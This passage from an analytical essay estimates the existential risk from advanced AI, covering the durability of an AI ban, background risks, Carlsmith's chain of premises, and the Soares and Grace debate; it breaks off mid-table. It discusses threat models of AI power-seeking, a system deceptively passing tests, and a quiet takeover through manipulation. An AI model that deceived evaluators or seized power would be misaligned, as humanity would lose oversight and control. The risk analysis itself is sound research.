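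Even a sincere agreement has to survive changes of government. The United States and the Soviet Union gave their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and also have nuclear weapons. The non-proliferation treaty still did a lot of good by keeping the number of nuclear states low, but a ban on advanced AI would fail as soon as one country built it.

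### How long a ban would last

A simple model gives the ban the same chance of breaking down every year. If that chance is h, the probability that the ban survives t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.13 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

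If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has even odds of lasting 34 years. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 32 years from its signing to the American withdrawal. One treaty is far too few to estimate a rate, but it suggests that 2% is not unreasonably pessimistic for an agreement between rivals.

If the yearly risk that a ban breaks down is constant and above zero, the chance that the ban survives approaches zero over time, so assuming a constant risk rules out a permanent ban. A ban can last for ever only if the yearly risk keeps falling quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 2% and halves every 25 years, perhaps because inspections improve and people get used to living without advanced AI. The chance that the ban never breaks down is then about 48%. But cheaper training could raise the risk. If it starts at only 0.5% and doubles every 20 years, the ban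 has a 51% chance of lasting 50 years and about a 1% chance of lasting 100.

The model also leaves out uncertainty about the rate. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, the chance of the ban surviving a century is the average of the two survival probabilities, 61% and 0.6%, which is 31%. Using the average yearly risk of 2.75% would instead give 6%. Most of the chance of a very long ban therefore comes from the possibility that bans of this kind are unusually stable.

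After a ban breaks down, rebuilding the industry might take years, and governments might restore the ban before anyone builds advanced AI. A ban like MIRI's may also end because it has succeeded, with governments lifting it once they know how to build aligned AI. That counts as a failure in the model, although it is a much better outcome than a secret project.

### Bans and pauses in the politics of 2026

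In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules for it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. It has not become law, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, with President Trump resisting stronger oversight.

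The sponsors' descriptions of the bill differ on the threshold. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would cover advanced AI. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains. Under that wording, an AI that only matched human abilities might be legal, unless it could also disempower humanity.

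The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for much less than a ban. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Straits Times, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*). By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories want the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but the same tools would also be useful for enforcing a ban.

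Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter but opposes a general pause. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Earlier in the year he had favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed a similar view about a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who feel unable to slow down safely on their own and want governments to restrain everyone.

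An international agreement looks further off. China has called American appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

Public opinion is more favourable, but the answers depend on the question. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll, but people who object to the speed of development may not want it to stop. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that when Politico's pollsters asked Americans to choose, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% to continue. Across the six countries in that poll, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, according to Digi24's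 *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. All six were Western, so the poll does not measure opinion in China, whose agreement a global ban would need.

Support was even higher for the Sanders and Casar proposal, which includes a permanent ban. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% of likely voters in favour and 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* mainly found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. A permanent ban would need support for generations, and polls taken during a few weeks of alarming news are weak evidence that support would last that long.

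AI researchers are divided too. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the breakdown: 39.2% wanted to slow down, 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace, and only 15.7% wanted to stop, with a temporary suspension. Cybernews, which ran the survey, questioned only 103 researchers, so even with a random sample the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and the true share in favour of slowing or stopping could be below half.

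None of these polls and surveys asked how likely a global ban is. A forecasting panel has given a 50% chance that a major government will restrict a model's release by 2030, but that is a far smaller step than a global ban. The US government already took that step earlier in 2026, when it blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, though it later relented. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented by 2035. Fragmented rules could include national bans, but they are hard to reconcile with an effective global ban.

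A permanent ban is unlikely, even on a fairly generous guess about whether governments will agree to one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they establish an effective global ban before anyone builds advanced AI. If the ban then has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that governments introduce it and keep it for a century is under 3%. If the yearly risk starts at 2% but halves every 25 years, the chance that they introduce it and it lasts forever is nearly 10%.

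## Existential risk in a world without advanced AI

A world that never builds advanced AI still faces background risk, meaning existential risk from other causes, such as nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and technologies not yet invented. Even a modest risk per century makes existential catastrophe nearly certain over enough centuries if the risk never falls. The probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is never built therefore depends on how background risk changes over the long run as well as on how high it is today.

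### Background risk by cause

The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. They are his personal judgements of the chance that each cause leads to an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
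| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves 1 in 15, or 6.7%. This is slightly too low for a world without advanced AI, because some of the futures that AI would have ruined would suffer another catastrophe instead. If the causes are independent, the other risks must combine to 7.4% to match Ord's total, while combining his estimates for those risks directly gives 8.7%. These differences hardly matter, since Ord thinks each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

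Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" risks make up about 96% of the non-AI sum. The "other" row covers lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird found the figures for unforeseen and other risks surprisingly high, at about 33 and 20 times the figure for nuclear war, respectively. He also doubted that anyone could know such numbers to within a factor of three. When estimates of many threats contain large errors, the highest estimates tend to be too high. Still, leaving out unforeseen risks would set them at zero, and a list drawn up in 1920 would have left out nuclear weapons.

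Natural risks are the only ones with a long record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ is the yearly extinction rate, the chance of lasting t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. Applying this weaker one-in-ten test to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. This is close to Ord's figure for natural disasters.

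Humanity's long survival may be biased evidence about extinction risk, because only a species that has survived can look back on its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long humans might take to become capable of science. If extinction rates had been very high, the few survivors would mostly have developed science early and would now see a short record. A long record is therefore still good evidence of low extinction rates, unless science had to take nearly 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread. The bounds on the extinction rate also fit the fossil record of other mammals and of mass extinctions.

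The bounds on natural risk do not limit the risk from human inventions. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been over four times the most cautious natural bound. Modern conditions can also make natural disasters worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites Seth Baum's warning that the natural bound ignores how a volcano or an asteroid might interact with the fragile systems people now depend on.

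### What has changed since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given about four years after the book, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. The world was no longer heading for the highest emissions scenario, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Changes in pandemic risk were mixed, since vaccine development had become much faster but language models were making it easier for people to learn how to engineer pathogens. A world that never builds advanced AI would still have the weaker AI that already exists, so the danger from these language models is part of background risk.

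ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives little support to the idea that a single familiar disaster would kill everyone. One team of modellers estimates that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although the survivors would be far less able to cope with anything else. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

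The risk from engineered organisms is harder to dismiss. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life, because they feared the bacteria could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Some people have also been willing to use a weapon of this kind. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill everyone outside its membership, tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve-agent attacks.

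*The risk of extinction from non AI threats seems really low*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the known extinction risks over the next hundred years below 0.01% if nobody develops AGI, which is less than a six-hundredth of Ord's 1 in 15. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord counts unforeseen threats and permanent collapse or dystopia, whereas the post counts only known threats of extinction. But even without the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, Ord's figures add up to about 3.7%, so most of the disagreement is about engineered pandemics. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute were also much less worried than Ord about engineered pathogens.

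Estimates of existential risk are easily mistaken for estimates of extinction risk. In a May 2026 lecture, an Australian minister gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of complete extinction (Australian Treasury, 2026), but that figure also covers catastrophes that leave survivors.

It seems reasonable to use 1 in 15 per century as a pessimistic working figure and to check what happens if the true risk is ten or a hundred times lower.

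### How risk compounds

If the existential risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that a ban lasts n years if r is its risk of breaking down each year.

| Risk per century | Survives 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 0.50 | 0.001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
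| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

At a risk of 1 in 15 per century, humanity has even odds of lasting a thousand years and one chance in a thousand of lasting ten thousand. Much lower risks also make survival unlikely over long enough periods. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which leaves a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

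The results are very different if risk falls. Suppose it starts at 1 in 15 and drops by a tenth each century, so that the second century's risk is 6% and the third's is 5.4%. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then about 51%. If the risk halves every century, the chance is about 87%. Humanity has a chance of never suffering a catastrophe only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the risk in the nth century is 1/15 divided by n, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. But the total grows so slowly that humanity would have about a 52% chance of lasting a million years and a 33% chance of lasting a billion.

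Uncertainty about the rate also raises the chance of long-term survival. If the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 1 in 15 or 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 45%, almost entirely because the lower figure may be right.

Ord does not expect the risk to stay at 1 in 6 per century. He gives humanity roughly a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential, according to a database of estimates compiled by Aird. Since the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first century is five in six, the chance of avoiding it in all later centuries must be at least 60%. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe for four centuries.

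### The time of perils

The view that risk is high now and will drop for good is the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It combines several claims:

1. Existential risk is high now, mainly because new technologies have given people the power to destroy themselves.
2. People can learn to control that power, or something else can control it for them.
3. The control will reduce the *total* risk to a very low level, including the risk from technologies nobody has yet invented.
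4. This will happen within a few centuries.
5. The risk will then stay low.

The fourth claim matters because the longer the dangerous period lasts, the less likely humanity is to reach the safe one. At a risk of 1 in 15 per century, the chance of reaching safety is 81% if the danger lasts three centuries and 3% if it lasts fifty centuries.

Aligned AI is one proposed way to make the other claims true. An aligned superintelligence might detect dangerous projects early and design defences against new pathogens, and do both reliably for as long as it ran. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a single agent in charge of civilisation could manage existential risks this way. On this view, declining to build advanced AI means staying in the time of perils, perhaps until it ends in catastrophe.

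In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to expect the drop in risk. He criticises three arguments for it, which appeal to wisdom, wealth and space settlement, and leaves aside the argument from AI as too large a subject for one paper. A world that never builds advanced AI would have to rely on something like these three to lower its risk, so his criticisms apply directly to that world.

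He first works out what reducing risk is worth if no drop is coming. Suppose that every century of human life has value v and every century carries risk r. Humanity can then expect future value of v(1 − r)/r, which is worth 14 centuries when r is 1 in 15. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for what follows, or v/r altogether, so the gain is

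f × r × v/r = fv

Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value. A higher risk doesn't make eliminating it more valuable, because a civilisation saved today would also be more likely to perish soon afterwards.

Reducing existential risk now is worth much more if we are in a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a low level and stays there. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century. People who think existential risk is high therefore need the time of perils hypothesis to argue that reducing it has astronomical value.

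### Could risk fall without advanced AI?

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would happen or how much it would reduce risk. Greater unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone on Earth instead of only their own citizens. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so representing everyone would increase the number of people either government protects less than sevenfold. That gain would be large but well short of what the hypothesis requires. Giving future generations a voice in politics might also help, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

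The argument from wealth seems more promising. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption goods, C, and one that produces safety, H. Existential risk at time t is

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

where δ, ε and β are constants. More consumption raises the risk and more safety lowers it. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption means less to them, while they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under some conditions the best allocation of resources drives risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

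Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that it fits the risks that worry people most. Engineered pandemics come from advances in biology, not from high consumption, and the same advances may serve both safety and weapons. Ord himself thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because people could also use the technology to steer asteroids towards the Earth. The proof also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather let others pay, and future generations have no vote. The proof still shows that risk does not have to rise with technology. Whether risk falls depends on how quickly safety research reduces it and whether anyone pays for that research.

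Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from those at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a misaligned superintelligence or a group of scientists determined to spread a deadly pathogen. A world without advanced AI would not face the superintelligence, which makes space settlement somewhat more attractive, but it would still face the pathogen. Settlements around distant stars would be safer because nothing can reach them faster than light. But they would take many millennia to establish, and at a risk of 1 in 15 per century, humanity's chance of surviving three millennia is about 13%.

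In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad on this last point. He accepts that existential risks seem to be multiplying, that dealing with them one at a time won't be enough, and that humanity therefore needs "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run.

The assumption that risk stays constant is also questionable. Commercial flying became far safer as the number of flights grew, without anyone needing a general theory of wisdom. But airlines made flying safer by learning from crashes, which is impossible with human extinction. People can learn something from near misses and smaller disasters, though Ord observed that even Covid led to disappointingly little spending on defences against future pandemics. Thorstad's criticisms show that a lasting drop in risk is unproven, not that it is unlikely. Anyone who thinks such a drop has even a 20% chance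 of happening in a world without advanced AI must also give that world a fair chance of surviving for a very long time.

### Is permanent stagnation a catastrophe?

Suppose a world without advanced AI avoids every disaster, and people live good lives on Earth for hundreds of millions of years with technology not far beyond today's. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation of this kind as an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity's potential would be lost.

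If a civilisation stays on Earth for a billion years, with a billion people alive at a time and each living for a century, it will contain 10¹⁶ lives. *Three Mistakes* cites an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. If each good life adds equally to the value of the future, the earthbound civilisation achieves one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible. On the scale where 0 is a lifeless universe and 1 is the best feasible future, that is almost the same as extinction.

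This counts against never building advanced AI only if the larger future is out of reach without it, which is not obvious. People might settle other star systems without advanced AI if they had millions of years, although Nate Soares argues that aliens would displace them. But the largest estimates count minds running on computers, and a society able to build those could probably build advanced AI.

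Whether never building advanced AI is an existential catastrophe also depends on why it is never built. If advanced AI is impossible, the best feasible future never included it, so people lose nothing by going without. If a ban prevents it, humanity keeps the potential to build it as long as a later generation could lift the ban. The ban would be an existential catastrophe only if it could no longer be reversed or no time remained to reverse it.

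Other people deny that the modest future loses anything important. Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, shows where they disagree with Bostrom. Parfit thought the second war many times worse, and Thorstad lists several reasons philosophers have given for agreeing. Extinction would leave shared projects unfinished, end every culture and family, and stop all art, science and philosophy. It would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. A long and good human future on Earth avoids all these losses except part of the last, since far fewer people would live than might have.

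The dispute is largely about whether it is bad that possible people never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. But this view also removes much of the usual case against painless extinction, which would likewise prevent future lives. Someone who wants to condemn extinction but not stagnation could argue instead that a civilisation's value grows more slowly as it gets older and larger. On this view, a civilisation that has lasted a hundred million years has already achieved most of what makes a civilisation worth having, and copying it across the galaxy would add little. This avoids the problem with the person-affecting view, but it implies that later good lives count for less because so many people have lived before them.

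Whether permanent stagnation counts as a catastrophe can change the risk estimate a great deal. In the invented table at the start, the never-built case has a probability of 0.1. If stagnation counts and advanced AI is the only way out of it, the risk in that case, with no deadline, rises from 0.3 to 1, and the total risk rises from 24.5% to 31.5%. With a deadline of 2100, the total would usually stay the same, because a world without advanced AI in 2100 could still build it later.

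## Estimating misalignment by multiplying a chain of premises

To estimate the risk from advanced AI if it is built, forecasters need the probability that it is misaligned and the probability that catastrophe follows. Neither can be calculated from historical records, so they often split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's 2021 report, which estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2070.

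### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that meet Carlsmith's threshold, described in the first section. He calls them APS systems, short for *advanced*, *planning* and *strategically aware*.

| Premise | Chance, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
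| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

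The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks people want done. The other 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead. That possibility looks less likely now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

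To count as aligned under this premise, a system need only avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets, even if it would seek power in others. Carlsmith worries that machine learning selects systems for their measurable behaviour, without letting developers choose or understand the systems' objectives. On the other hand, training hard against visible power-seeking may help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but only if it cares about being deployed, stands to gain from it and escapes detection. He gives the premise a probability of 40%.

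A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and developers have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. But some developers are less careful than others, and competition pressures the careful ones to keep up. He gives the next step only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from the loss of all human control, and people may recover. He gives the final step 95% because there is a small chance that misaligned AI would create a good future. Whether disempowerment would also mean extinction is a separate question.

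In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Bates points out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that Carlsmith does not seem to have published which premises had changed. *AI Probability Trees* adds that he no longer fully endorses the original figures. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%.

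### The risk once people build such systems

The first two premises are about whether anyone will build APS systems. Without them, the chain gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a risk of about 10% by 2070 if such systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, and about 8% if we assume only that they are feasible.

The 2022 revision is harder to convert. If the first two premises still multiply to 52%, a total of 10% implies a 19% risk once the systems are feasible and wanted. If Carlsmith had become 90% confident that both hold, the same total would imply 11%. Someone may therefore give a higher total because they expect AI sooner, even if they don't think alignment is harder.

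The remaining four premises give rough estimates of the two numbers needed for the misaligned case. The alignment and damage premises together give a 26% chance of AI misaligned enough to do enormous harm, and the last two give a 38% chance of existential catastrophe if that happens. They are rough because AI that pursues unwanted goals without causing a trillion dollars of damage also counts as misaligned. Including it would raise the probability of the misaligned case and lower the risk of catastrophe in that case. The 38% is far below the invented 90% in the first section's table, mainly because Carlsmith thinks people have a good chance of regaining control after a disaster.

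### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the exact probability that all of them are true if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way and may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 45% chance, and multiplying 45% by itself three times gives 9%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

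½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.26

Multiplying a chain of premises can reproduce this answer, but only if the forecaster updates each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the probability of the second step rises from 45% to 72%. If the second step also happens, the probability of the third rises to 79%.

Correlation can also reduce the risk. A trillion-dollar disaster would show that AI systems are dangerous, but it would also give governments a reason to shut them down. Some developers may have aligned systems by then, which could help contain the misaligned ones.

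The number of premises can also bias the estimate. Someone who won't put more than 90% on any premise can't get above 53% with six of them. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing his argument into three premises, which gave 4.6%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes explicitly. It is a diagram that gives each proposition a probability for every combination of its direct causes. One such model came from a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The model gives an 80% chance of sufficient incentive to build and deploy AGI if the system's dangerous features are hidden, but 1% if people can tell that it has the wrong goals and can escape their control. If people build AGI, the model gives a 5.3% chance (±3.4 percentage points) that it causes an existential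 catastrophe by 2070 and an 11.2% chance (±6.9 points) by 2100.

The model's structure improves on a simple chain, but its inputs are weak. It uses a 20% chance that by 2070 an AGI would have access to enough infrastructure to cause a catastrophe. Doubling that guess would roughly double the result. The overall risk by 2070, including worlds without AGI, is only 1.7%, partly because the model multiplies a 65% chance of affordable computing power by a separate 65% chance of a workable design. Carlsmith's 65% already covers whether people can build APS systems, so the model seems to count some of the same uncertainty twice.

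### Routes outside the chain

Catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false, so Carlsmith describes his result as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

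The damage premise is the easiest to get around. People might hand more and more authority to an AI that seems trustworthy, or it might gain influence through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither route needs a trillion dollars of visible damage before humans lose control. Carlsmith's figures leave a 35% chance that no such damage occurs. If a quiet takeover had a 10% chance in those worlds, it would add

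0.40 × 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013

and raise the risk from 9.9% to 11.2%.

Carlsmith leaves out AI that gives the wrong people too much power, and this estimate should leave it out too. Under the definitions used here, an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned, so adding it to the misaligned case as well would count it twice.

Forecasters also cannot assume that the routes are independent. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from reckless users, but it also concentrates power.

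### Wide uncertainty

Carlsmith's low and high estimates for his premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using a single figure for each premise doesn't show this spread.

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of three steps is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, and that the steps are independent. The eight possible combinations give these risks:

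| Steps with a 90% chance | Share of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Half the combinations have a risk below 1%, but a few very dangerous ones raise the average to 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%.

Bates found the same pattern with real estimates. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the average answers for each step multiplied to an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe at any time, assuming somebody invents AGI. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

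Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated risks. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers, so very low values pull it down sharply. In the example above, it would be 2.7%. Bates puts the simple mean at perhaps 15%, which is the better estimate of how likely catastrophe is. If the eight worlds in the table are equally likely, the chance of catastrophe is the simple mean of their risks, 12.5%.

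The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. It works there because they wanted the chance that there are no other civilisations, which depends on the whole spread of possibilities and not just the average. For AI risk, the spread is mainly useful for deciding what to investigate. The 14 self-described experts in Bates's survey gave an average chance of 76% that a dangerous AI would disempower humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents. That gap accounts for most of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. Bates concedes that the simulation fails if the steps are correlated, since drawing each answer separately removes any link between them.

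A reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for building probability models, shows why a falling median is not reassuring. As the modellers widened the uncertainty around his six probability estimates, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. If they had instead modelled *survival* as requiring several steps, more uncertainty would have raised the median risk.

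Forecasters must also decide how much to trust the chain as a whole. Carlsmith generally suspects that such specific visions of the future tend to be wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it. Adjusting for such doubts can change the estimate more than any single premise. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why* calculates a 42% risk from an argument with eleven claims, then lowers it to 17% to allow for these doubts. The author's previous estimate used a method that reduced the risk by more than a factor of ten, and abandoning that method explains most of the increase since then.

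### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires several things to happen. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that survival requires several things to go right. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that has AGI must manage it safely, and someone must find a way to use it that prevents global destruction. Failure at any one is enough for ruin, which Soares considers more than 90% likely within our lifetimes. If the risk is 90%, each of the three requirements has on average about a 46% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met.

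MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI's abilities. Speed or mathematical skill alone might let AI quickly outperform humans, so the absence of one of these advantages would not make people much safer.

Grace (2022) takes the other side in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. For catastrophe, AI systems must pursue goals in a way that makes them want control of everything, those goals must be bad enough, and the systems must be able to overpower humanity. Grace finds gaps at each point:

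- An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan like a capable executive without any drive to take over the world on Walmart's behalf. If it cares only about the next few years, it also has little reason to plot for the long term.
- People's values differ too, so a small difference between an AI's values and ours may be tolerable. Image generators learned human faces from examples and rarely leave off the nose, and AI might learn values about as well. Grace allows that this fails if a system merely pretends to share them.
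- Human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help, so an AI somewhat smarter than one person could not match a whole society.

The argument about cooperation is less reassuring when a company can run thousands of copies of one system, and Grace accepts that many AIs together might outdo large groups of people. The point about values is stronger, because it shows that imperfect alignment does not by itself prove doom.

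If each requirement had a 50% chance, the risk would be 12.5% under Grace's three requirements for catastrophe and 87.5% under Soares's three requirements for survival. The multiplication is valid in both cases, so the dispute must be about which requirements to include and how likely each one is. Soares also reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave figures for a three-step version, which make the disagreement easier to locate.

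| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
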